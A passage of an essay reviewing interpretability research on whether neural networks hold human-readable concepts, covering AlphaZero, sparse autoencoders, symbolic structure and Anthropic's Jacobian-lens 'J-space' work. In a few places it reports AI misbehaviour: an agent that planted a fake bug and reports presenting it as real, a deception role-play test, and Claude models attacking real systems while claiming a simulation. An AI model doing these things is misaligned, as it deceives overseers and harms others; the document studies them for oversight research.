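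### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. It had the rules but no human games to imitate, so its concepts could easily differ from those of human players. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't have and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

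The researchers took positions in which AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another, and searched its activations for directions that separated the two. They kept a direction only if it passed two tests. First, another network had to be able to learn the concept it represented. To test this, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in other positions. Second, the direction had to be novel, meaning that it fitted AlphaZero's own games better than it fitted human games.

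The grandmasters first tried to solve some of the positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices, then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people lack, but that this knowledge is "not beyond human grasp". The players learned from examples, without definitions, so they could apply a concept that nobody had put into words. Under the definition used here, being able to apply a concept is enough to make it readable in content.

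Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with this type of puzzle. A bigger limitation is that the researchers had discarded every concept that another network failed to learn, so the experiment tested only those that were likely to be teachable. It shows that people can learn some of what a superhuman system discovers, but it doesn't measure what share of AlphaZero's concepts they could learn. The players were also among the best in the world, and an overseer may not have that level of expertise.

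### Networks that agree with each other

If concepts come from the world, networks with different training should end up with similar ones. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which networks converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data as they become more capable. A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text would come to represent the world in much the same way.

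Their main evidence came from lists of nearest neighbours. Take a large set of pictures with captions, and give the pictures to an image network and the captions to a language model. For each item *i*, list the *k* items whose activations are most similar to its own, first in network A and then in network B. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

*m* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*)| / *k*,

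where *n* is the number of items and *N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) is network A's list for item *i*. Better language models overlapped more with image networks, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. With lists of ten, that means sharing one or two neighbours. This is small, though well above chance, since two random lists of ten from a thousand items would share 0.1 on average.

Other measures of similarity compare the whole arrangement of items. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these scores can rise just because the networks are bigger. To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that those from one network no longer matched those from the other, and counted only the similarity above what remained after shuffling, which had to be accidental. The apparent convergence of whole arrangements then largely disappeared.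 The overlap between neighbours survived, even between pictures and text, but the distances to those neighbours differed between networks. For example, wasps and bees might be the nearest neighbours of hornets in two networks, but much closer to hornets in one than in the other.

According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), the dispute arises because the Platonic hypothesis claims a very strong kind of agreement, while the evidence, overlap between neighbours, shows one of the weaker kinds. The weaker result still gives the necessity view some support. An image network trained without captions can't have learned its neighbours from human writing, so if they match a language model's, the most likely explanation is that some things in the world resemble each other. But people chose what to photograph, and that could account for part of the match.

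As with natural latents, agreement between networks doesn't show that people can read them. The overlap score also doesn't measure which directions in a network's activations stand for which concepts. If you rotated all the activations together, every item would keep the same neighbours, but the direction that stood for "spider" would change. So even a perfect score wouldn't identify a single concept, let alone show that the network used it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that agreement can't establish what a representation is about without an analysis of the tasks it serves.

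People can also understand networks that solve the same problem in different ways. Researchers studied how individual networks do modular addition and worked out more than one of the mechanisms they use.

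## Are the concepts inside language models human ones, or do the tools find only those?

The network that adds by turning circles does only one thing, so researchers could study its weights directly. A language model does far more, and nobody can go through all its activations by hand. Researchers often train a second, much simpler network to split the activations into features, and try to name each feature. If the named features look familiar, the model may think in familiar concepts, or this procedure may be bad at finding unfamiliar ones.

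### How features get their names

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. This one takes a list of activations *h*, turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths *z*, and uses those strengths to rebuild the original:

*ĥ* = *z*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + *z*<sub>3</sub>*d*<sub>3</sub> + …

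Each *d* is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers call the set of directions a dictionary. If each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, the dictionary might have 32,768 entries. It is "sparse" because only a few entries, perhaps 64, have a nonzero strength for any one token.

In the standard version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(|*z*<sub>1</sub>| + |*z*<sub>2</sub>| + |*z*<sub>3</sub>| + …).

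The first part measures the autoencoder's error in rebuilding the activations. The second is a penalty that grows with the total strength of the features it used, scaled by λ.

Suppose the activations are two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations perfectly with a strength of 3 for the first direction and 4 for the second, at a penalty of 7λ. It can also use the third direction alone with a strength of 5, at a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the single direction. If the network uses that direction as a unit, the autoencoder has found a real feature, but if two separate features happened to be present together, it has merged them.

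Barez and colleagues describe a feature that seems to detect words starting with "s" but doesn't activate on the word "short", because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Anyone who relied on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't encoded the first letter. The number of concepts found depends on the size of the feature dictionary. A feature for "bank" in a small dictionary may split into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger one.

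The autoencoder produces directions without names. To name a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and work out what they have in common, often with an automated system. If the passages are about tarantulas, webs and money spiders, the label will be "spider". This method can only label patterns that a person or a language model can put into words, and a label that fits the strongest activations may be wrong for weaker ones.

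A good label also doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues in which features matched recognisable properties of the input but had little effect on the network's computation. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's answers, whether activating the feature alone produces the concept, and whether the feature affects anything else.

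It is hard to count the features that cannot be given a stable label, partly because the features change from one training run to the next. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data, from different random starting points, the two dictionaries often share fewer than half of their features. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones that depend on context vary. In badly tuned autoencoders, between 10 and 50 per cent of the features hardly ever activate.

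These figures suggest a possible bias: if researchers trust the features that keep reappearing, and those mostly have clear meanings, the published features will look more familiar than the dictionaries as a whole. The figures don't measure the share of features that people can't label, because a feature could appear in every dictionary and mean nothing to anyone, or appear in only one and be easy to name.

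### What the dictionary leaves out

An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly. The usual measure of what it misses is the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = Σ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / Σ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average of all the activations. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and an FVU of 1 is no better than guessing the average every time. Researchers call whatever is missing "dark matter". For instance, Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for a middle layer of a Claude model explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, so up to 35 per cent was dark. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that researchers have published several different quantities under this name, and they can't be compared directly.

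Even one well-defined score can mislead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an autoencoder for the model Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 per cent of the variance, which sounds nearly perfect. However, almost all of that variance lay along a single direction. If *w*<sub>1</sub> is that direction's share of the total, and the autoencoder gets it almost exactly right, then

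FVU<sub>content</sub> / FVU<sub>total</sub> ≈ 1 / (1 − *w*<sub>1</sub>),

where "content" means everything outside that direction. For Qwen, this ratio was about 890, which makes *w*<sub>1</sub> about 99.9 per cent. The autoencoder had missed 33 per cent of the content. Across the models tested, standard autoencoders with 64 active features missed between 12 and 33 per cent. Handling the dominant direction separately cut Qwen's error by about a third, but cut the error in the other models by less than 5 per cent.

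Some of this dark matter probably consists of ordinary features that the autoencoders failed to learn. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose autoencoders for the model Gemma-2-9b with ones trained only on clinical text. The specialised ones left a smaller error on such text. Much of what the general-purpose ones missed could have been added to a dictionary as more directions, as ordinary features are. What the specialised ones missed was less like a set of directions.

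A larger dictionary might therefore recover some, but perhaps not all, of what is missing. Joshua Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the error as dictionaries grew, and the error seemed to level off above zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that nobody has established why. The remaining error could be noise, familiar concepts in a form the tool handles badly, or concepts people would struggle to understand.

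The missing part affects the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on an 18-layer model in which researchers replaced the MLP in every layer with a related kind of sparse decomposition. On ordinary text, the altered model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's only about half the time. An explanation built from the decomposition's features would therefore be incomplete even if every feature had a perfect label.

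### Seven days on a circle

Some structures are easy to understand but are a poor match for a list of separately named features. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle. They found it by grouping related autoencoder features and examining the shape that each group traced out. If Monday is day 0, then day *d* sits roughly at the point

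(cos(2π*d*/7), sin(2π*d*/7)).

The days of the week lie on a circle, each about 51 degrees from the next, so counting forward means rotating around it, as in the network that added modulo 113. Going two days forward, from Saturday to Monday, is a rotation of about 103 degrees. The months also form a circle.

To test whether the models use this circular arrangement, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B sentences to complete, such as "Two days from Monday is". They then changed only the part of the activations that held the circle, moving the starting day to another day's position. In early layers, this changed the answers nearly as much as replacing the full activations with those for the other day. So the models do use the circle, which makes it a representation in the strict sense.

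Anyone who has seen a clock can understand this circle, but no single word describes a position on it or the relation between all seven days. A dictionary that gave each day its own entry would have seven familiar labels but miss the order that connects them. A concept with ordinary content can therefore look alien when studied with a tool, because of its shape. The circle isn't evidence for either view about where concepts come from, since the seven-day week is a human convention that the models presumably learned from text.

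### Familiar judgments

Researchers can also avoid activations altogether and ask whether models group things as people do. In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues repeatedly showed language models three objects and asked which was the odd one out. Given a spider, an ant and a hammer, most people would pick the hammer. The researchers collected millions of such answers about 1,854 objects and gave each object a list of 66 numbers that best predicted the choices. In this method, the probability that objects *i* and *j* stay together while *k* is the odd one out is

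*P* = exp(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>·*x*<sub>*j*</sub>) / [exp(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>·*x*<sub>*j*</sub>) + exp(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>·*x*<sub>*k*</sub>) + exp(*x*<sub>*j*</sub>·*x*<sub>*k*</sub>)],

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the list for object *i*, and *x*<sub>*i*</sub>·*x*<sub>*j*</sub> is large when the two objects score highly on the same numbers. The objects clustered much as they do in people's judgments, and people could interpret what the 66 numbers stood for.

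This is good evidence that models and people judge the similarity of everyday objects in similar ways. It is weaker evidence about what else the models contain. All the objects were things people had already named, so the experiment could not find a category that cuts across human ones. The 66 numbers also summarise the models' choices, which the models may reach by quite different steps.

### Replacing activations with a formula

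A more direct test is to remove a network's own activations and put something understandable in their place. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, did this with the scheme that Smolensky proposed in 1990, in which a network stores "John loves Mary" by multiplying the list for each person by the list for their role. Smolensky himself worked on the study. For a structure with several parts, the formula is

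*h* ≈ *W*(*f*<sub>1</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>2</sub> + …) + *b*,

where each *f* stands for a part, such as "cats", and each *r* for its role, such as "subject". *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result, so the numbers may look meaningless even when the structure is simple.

The researchers first propose a set of roles. They fit the formula to a network's activations, then replace those activations with the formula's output and check whether the network still gives the right answers. The formula is much more limited than a neural network, so the substitution could easily fail. In networks trained to reverse lists of letters, roles based on each letter's position from both ends worked in at least 99.98 per cent of cases, while a version that recorded the letters without their order did badly. In networks trained to alphabetize the letters, for which the original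 order doesn't matter, the version without order worked well.

The main experiment used GPT-OSS, an OpenAI language model, on six tasks that included arithmetic, logic puzzles, predicting the output of code and turning active sentences into passive ones. The researchers replaced, at every layer, the activations for the parts of the input that varied. With the best set of roles, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal on every task.

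The researchers could also edit a single part. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model should answer −14. Subtracting the formula's pattern for "3 in this position" and adding the pattern for "8 in this position" should make it answer −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they could move "polite" from the tourists to the economists, and the model behaved as if it had been given the altered sentence. Across 31 kinds of edit, the success rate averaged about 90 per cent.

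The model might have one pattern for "scientist as subject" and an unrelated one for "scientist as object", which would make these results less interesting. To check, the researchers fitted the formula without certain words in certain roles, then tested it on those combinations. If the patterns were unrelated, the formula would match the missing words to their places only by chance, which with three words means one time in six. It did substantially better than chance on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, so the model mostly builds these patterns from reusable parts.

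This supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's idea that systematic thought has recombinable parts, but the parts in GPT-OSS are only approximately symbolic. In one experiment, a separate network reconstructed complex sentences from the activations at the final full stop. It was correct 71 per cent of the time with GPT-OSS's own activations and 96 per cent with the formula's version of them. McCoy and colleagues think the model contains a noisy form of the structure and the formula a clean one. They add that the departures from the formula might be more than noise and could give networks abilities that a purely symbolic system lacks.

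Like the argument from systematicity, the experiment is about how concepts combine, not which concepts a model has. The researchers supplied the roles, and the parts were words, numbers and symbols from the input. They also chose tasks whose structure people already understand, which may help explain why the formula did so much better than the sparse decomposition that matched only half of a model's choices on ordinary text. The formula's success on passive sentences doesn't show that it could replace activations while a model writes a novel.

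Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that networks typically learn from data produced by symbolic systems, such as people using language. GPT-OSS could have picked up its structure from such data. The small networks that rearranged letters had no human text to learn from, yet several different designs developed the same kind of structure. Their tasks were about the order of symbols, so the results show that a task can produce recombinable parts, but not that every task would.

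### Distinctions nobody can name

Pierucci and colleagues doubt that results like these come from a fair sample of a model's concepts. They use *M* for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and *H* for those that people can adequately relate to human concepts. The remainder is

*X* = *M* \ *H*,

which they call the model's xeno-representations.

Their doubt is fair for probes, which start from a human concept. It applies less to sparse autoencoders, which learn their directions before anyone names them. Researchers could reasonably look for *X* among the features no one has named, if they also check whether the model uses them.

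To make such a search possible, Pierucci and colleagues separate locating a representation from saying what it means. Researchers could reliably detect and alter a feature known only by a number, such as 20,417. They might learn which inputs activate it, which other features it resembles and how the model behaves without it, and still not know what those inputs have in common.

Their formal argument that *X* might contain something starts from the number of possible distinctions, or ways to sort a network's states into two groups. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, so in principle someone could list them all. If the network has infinitely many possible states, we can pair each description with a different state and define a new distinction that disagrees with the first description about the first state, the second about the second, and so on. This distinction differs from every description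 on the list, so no finite description can express it. The argument is a version of Georg Cantor's proof that some infinite sets are larger than others.

The proof is correct, but it applies to anything with infinitely many states. If a thermostat's temperature can take any value on a continuous scale, there are more ways to divide those temperatures into two groups than language can describe. The thermostat uses only one of them, such as "below 19 degrees", and that one is easy to describe. Pierucci and colleagues accept that the proof does not show which distinctions a trained model uses.

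The argument is weaker than that concession suggests. A trained network is a finite program with a finite set of numbers, so the program itself is a finite description of anything the network computes. No trained network could use the indescribable distinctions in Cantor's proof. For real networks, whose numbers have limited precision, Pierucci and colleagues replace the proof with the claim that a distinction's description may be far too long to be useful. That is a sensible worry, which SHA-256 also raises, but it is again only a possibility.

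#### What would count as alien?

Pierucci and colleagues sometimes describe *X* as containing distinctions that people have no adequate concept for, and sometimes as containing distinctions that people couldn't represent at all. The difference matters for the necessity view. The chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero were missing from human chess, so they would have belonged to *X* in the first sense until the grandmasters learned them. But if a readable concept is one that people have or could learn, these concepts were readable all along.

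*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the idea that people can understand AI as a conjecture. A counterexample would have to be a concept that people cannot understand, not just one that is new to them.

Freiesleben's *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* argues that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts to perform complex tasks, and that the evidence suggests they don't store these concepts in individual units. This middle position fits the results so far better than either extreme. It also means that we can't estimate the unfamiliar part of a model from the familiar part, because the same activations may contain both.

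#### Has anyone found one?

The xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues catalogue are hypothetical, and people could read some of them. One, the "echoid", makes distant words in a text more likely to share a particular letter. That would be a strange thing for a model to track, but they say people could describe it completely. Another makes the activations for unrelated inputs drift towards the same region for no reason that anyone can identify. If somebody found this one, it would be a candidate for a concept that people can't read.

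They also imagine a point halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about what mathematical systems can't prove about themselves. Any two lists of numbers have a midpoint, so the existence of this one is not significant by itself. It would matter only if the model used it, for example if moving from one concept to the other changed the model's writing in a regular way that nobody could describe.

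The closest real precedents Pierucci and colleagues give come from machine senses. An electronic nose combines several gas sensors, and networks trained on its readings can learn to tell smells apart in ways that have no everyday names. But people also lack names for plenty of smells they recognise, and chemists can often say what a sensor is responding to. Pierucci and colleagues also discuss incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems while writing that they were in a simulation, but say that these are not evidence of xeno-representations.

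Dark matter, the part of a model's activations that the tools leave unexplained, isn't a confirmed example of unreadable concepts either, because researchers haven't isolated a stable pattern in it, shown that the model uses it, and then failed to teach it to people. It could contain unreadable concepts or more familiar ones. This is too uncertain for supporters of the by-product view to count all of it as evidence, or for supporters of the necessity view to assume that better tools will make it familiar.

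### Teaching a model a new word

If a model has a useful concept that people lack, people could name it and learn to use it, as they do with new concepts of their own. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen, proposed adding a word for such a concept to the model's vocabulary. The new word is represented by a list of numbers, as the model's other tokens are. Researchers train only that list, on examples of the concept, so the word has to work through abilities the model already has.

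For example, researchers might invent a word for a certain kind of short answer. They would put the word in requests, pair those requests with answers of the right length, and adjust the numbers that represent the word in the model until the model tended to produce such answers. In their first experiments, one new word controlled the length of a model's answers and another made them more varied.

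In a 2025 follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt and three colleagues taught models new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked the models what the words meant. One model defined a word trained on incorrect answers as a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. That is close, but a complete and coherent answer can still be wrong.

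A model can easily produce a plausible definition that has nothing to do with how it uses the word, so the researchers tested the definitions. They replaced the new word in a request with the model's definition. If the model behaved as it had with the new word, the definition had captured at least part of what the word did. Other methods produce descriptions of the activations themselves. One of these, the natural language autoencoder, then tries to rebuild the activations from the description.

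Some definitions passed this test without making sense to people. The researchers call these "machine-only synonyms", words that seem unrelated to a human reader but affect the model similarly. For instance, when they asked about a word for short answers, one of the synonyms was "lack". People wouldn't ordinarily ask for a "lack answer", but the request made the model's answers shorter.

The concept in that case was ordinary, since the researchers had chosen short answers themselves. Only the model's association between "lack" and brevity was odd, and even that makes some sense once someone points it out. Because the experiments started with human concepts, they show that a model can learn and partly explain a new name for one, but not that it can explain a concept people have never had.

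To test that, researchers would have to take their examples from an unnamed pattern in the activations, much as the AlphaZero study took chess positions from the program's own preferences. The synonyms also show why the test must include people. Putting a definition back into the model shows only whether the model can use it, and "lack" would pass. Researchers would also have to give the definition to people and see whether they could pick out new examples of the concept.

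## Can a language model's silent reasoning be put into words?

Hewitt and colleagues got definitions of invented words by asking models for them. Researchers at Anthropic have instead tried reading words from a model's activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the method they used to find "spider" inside Claude while it was working out how many legs a web-spinning animal has. They searched for patterns that make the model more likely to say a given word later, and these patterns turned out to carry much of its silent reasoning. This is roughly what someone might expect if what a thinker can say shapes how it thinks.

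### From activations to words

The method, the Jacobian lens, takes its name from the Jacobian, a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs are the activations for one token at a middle layer. The outputs are the last layer's activations, from which the model chooses what to write, for the same token and every later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 passages of text:

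*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = **E**[∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>],

where ℓ is the layer, *t* is the token's position, *t*′ is the same position or a later one, and **E** is the average over positions and passages. To read an activation, they multiply it by the averaged table and treat the result as if it came from the last layer:

lens(*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>) = softmax(*W*<sub>U</sub> norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub>*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>)).

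Here "norm" rescales the list, *W*<sub>U</sub> is the model's own table for scoring every token in its vocabulary, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities rank the whole vocabulary, and researchers read the top few words. The same tables give each token its own direction in the activations at each layer.

Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and in the last layer the first number counted towards "spider" and the second towards "hammer". If the later layers typically doubled the second number and then swapped the two, a middle-layer activation of (1, 3) would end up as (6, 1), which means "spider". An older method, the logit lens, reads every layer as if it were the last, so it would wrongly read (1, 3) as "hammer".

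Strengthening the spider pattern while the model is answering the question about webs makes "8" more likely. In most other texts it doesn't make "8" more likely, but it still tends to make the word "spider" more likely somewhere in what follows. Averaging over many texts keeps this general tendency and removes most effects specific to particular texts.

The lens often shows steps that the model never writes. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list in turn, each at a later layer than the last.

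### Swapping one idea for another

A word could appear on the list without contributing to the answer. To rule this out, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the patterns for "spider" and "ant" were present, swapped the two strengths and left the rest of the activation unchanged. This swap changed the answer from 8 to 6. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), swapping "France" for "China" changed four answers: the capital became Beijing, the language Chinese, the continent Asia and the currency the yuan. The model therefore can't have been relying on a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. It had one reusable unit, which fits the definition of a concept used here.

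These examples worked better than most. On 50 questions that each had one unstated step, the swap produced the intended answer for 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Most failures involved ideas that had been only weakly present on the lens, and number words did worst. The model may handle small numbers differently, or its patterns for them may not match the tokens.

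Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the unstated animal took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it. If the pattern for "spider" simply contained a little of the pattern for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The most telling experiment compared the effects of word patterns with those of everything else in a model's activations. The researchers averaged the activations over prompts that hinted at the same thing, such as China, in different ways, which gave them a pattern for China that didn't depend on the lens. They then split this pattern into two parts, one built from at most 25 word patterns and the other containing the remainder. The word part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended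 in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant word patterns fixed. So the remainder affected answers mostly because later layers turned it back into word patterns.

### What the model can do without them

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a few word patterns. To see what depends on it, they removed the ten strongest word patterns at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest band, accuracy on multi-step questions fell to near zero. The model could still write fluently, judge whether a text was positive or negative, and find answers in a passage. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. On school mathematics problems, it coped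 much better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps held results that the model would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

The same information can be inside the J-space for one task and outside it for another. When the model continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it must track how many characters it has written. The lens shows no numbers during this task, but it does when someone asks how long a line is. Changing the numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties then changed the model's answer from "46" to "65". The equivalent change did not affect where the model broke its lines.

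This example shows that what lies outside the J-space is not necessarily alien. People can easily understand a count of characters, even when the model uses it without any pattern for a number word. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-space with features from sparse autoencoders, and found that the features outside it mostly concerned grammar and bookkeeping. But sparse autoencoders may favour recognisable patterns.

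The J-space is small. It typically contains about 25 active word patterns at a time and never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance in the activations. It holds even fewer separate ideas, because reading "shark" also activates "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any one point across all layers, close to the four or so items people can hold in mind, and only one or two were present at a single layer. But the record of a long process would still be too long to read in practice. At 25 words for each of ten layers, a 1,000-token document would produce 250,000 words, which would take nearly 17 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

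### How much like a human workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues designed their experiments around global workspace theory. In this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work unconsciously, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a small shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Claude's word patterns have several of the expected properties. The model can report them, bring them up when asked and use them for different tasks. The researchers also gave the model an artificial blend of two country names. Early layers followed the blend smoothly, but the activations tipped sharply towards one country or the other from a little over a third of the way through the network.

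*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three responses that Anthropic invited. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They note that the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, while a language model passes information through its layers once for each token. They also note that word patterns tend to be either strongly active or nearly inactive, as they would expect if a system used continuous numbers to imitate symbols. This fits Fodor's idea of a language of thought, but it provides little evidence about which symbols a mind must have.

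Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, are more cautious in their commentary. They accept that some of Claude's representations are specially available for reasoning and report, but not that they clearly form a single system. The lens selects patterns with large effects on the model's later output, so it may pick out patterns that influence many parts of the network for different reasons. They also think the results are evidence of access consciousness, but are highly uncertain whether Claude feels anything. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explainer, likewise concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

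Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports reproducing the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, so they are unlikely to be peculiar to Claude. On some prompts, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the unstated step, which made it less clear that the model takes the steps in order. He is more interested in the evidence for a working memory where the model keeps intermediate results than in whether the comparison with the brain holds. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting what a model might be thinking, but also to miss things and raise false alarms.

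### Training what a model would say

If a model reasons with things it could say, changing what it would say should change how it reasons, even when nobody asks it to say anything. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5. They interrupted unfinished tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and had the model write answers based on principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. They then trained the model to give these answers without seeing the principles. The training covered only these answers, not the model's behaviour in the tasks.

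The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to write a progress report after an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself. A language model scored each report from 0 for an open admission to 1 for presenting the fake bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another test, the model played a professional with secret instructions to mislead the user, and its average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

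After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" ranked higher on the lens before the model had written anything. Removing the patterns for 176 such words raised the trained model's dishonesty score from 0.07 to 0.22 but did not change the untrained model's score. In the role-playing test, removing 63 such patterns raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 and the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48.

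The test with the planted bug is strong evidence that the training changed behaviour through these word patterns. It is weaker evidence that rehearsing an answer to an interruption was necessary, since other training on texts about honesty might have made the same words more active. The result matters to the dispute mainly because Gurnee and colleagues predicted the effect from the link between speaking and reasoning before they found it.

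### Why would the workspace consist of words?

These results seem to support the by-product view. Nietzsche thought that people are conscious only of what they could put into signs, and Claude apparently does its flexible reasoning with what it could put into words. But Anthropic reads the workspace as "a general solution that intelligent systems arrive at", which sounds much more like the necessity view, and Dehaene and Naccache suggest something similar.

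The two readings concern different parts of the finding. A small format that many processes can share may be a general solution for minds whose parts have to work together, for the reasons Shea gives. That doesn't mean the format has to consist of words. Anthropic suspects that Claude's workspace consists of words because producing them is the only action Claude can take. Gurnee and colleagues add that most of Claude's input is also text. They predict that image-generating models might develop a visual part of the workspace. By the same reasoning, the workspace of a machine that only moved a robot arm might consist of movements.

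Nanda explains how a model's internal ideas could come to match words without any need for people to understand them. A model given the name "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" before the next question appears, which might be about his sport, his team or his fame. Many parts of the network then use that idea, so they need a shared direction for it. Almost any direction would work, but the model sometimes has to write "basketball", and training on many texts repeatedly pulls the shared direction towards the one that produces the word, while other influences tend to cancel out.

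If this is right, the model needs reusable units because its parts have to coordinate, and those units resemble words because its outputs are words. The first point supports the necessity view's claim about structure. The second point supports the by-product view's claim that an AI's concepts follow its training, but not that view's claim that communication produces reusable units. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space even in a model that had only learned to predict text, before it was trained as an assistant. That model had not been trained to make itself understood to a listener, although it learned from text by people who had to make themselves understood.

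The evidence for a general solution is also weaker than Anthropic's wording suggests. Claude and Qwen both learned from human writing, so they could have picked up human ways of organising a problem. Finding a similar workspace in a system that had never learned from people would be much better evidence. Researchers would need a different tool to look for it, because a system with no words has no vocabulary for the lens to search.

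### What a list of words leaves out

The Jacobian lens could not have found a wordless workspace. It ranks only the tokens in the model's vocabulary, so every activation gets a top-ranked token, even if none fits. Butlin and colleagues suggest that Claude's true workspace may only partly overlap with the J-space. That workspace might have one pattern for "sheepdog", which may not be a single token, and separate patterns for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on.

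The paper contains hints of this. In some layers, certain sparse autoencoder features affect the rest of the network even more strongly than word patterns do, and Gurnee and colleagues think those features may be closer to the true workspace. They also report that some lists of top words make no sense to them. These lists could come from errors in the method, concepts with no one-word name, or thoughts that the researchers don't recognise. They haven't measured how common such lists are, though that figure would help most in settling the dispute.

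The comparison between word patterns and the remainder covered only ideas that have names, such as countries and animals. For those ideas, the model's reasoning depended mostly on the part of the activation tied to words. The comparison doesn't show whether the same is true of ideas without names, which might work through patterns that the lens assigns to the wrong words or misses altogether.

A list also loses the relations between ideas. The lens would show "John", "loves" and "Mary" whether John loved Mary or Mary loved John. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument depends on that difference. McCoy and colleagues found that a language model's activations record which word plays which role, so the missing information is probably in the model. An overseer who sees "user", "deceive" and "agent" would need to know whether the agent plans to deceive the user or suspects the user of deceiving it.

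### Sentences instead of lists

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic described in May 2026, can express such relations because they turn an activation into ordinary prose. One language model, the verbaliser, receives the activation *h* and writes a description of it. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation as *ĥ*. The two models are trained to make *ĥ* match *h*. As with sparse autoencoders, the match is scored as 1 − FVU, where FVU is the fraction of variance in *h* that *ĥ* leaves unexplained. A score of 1 means that the activation was rebuilt exactly from the text.

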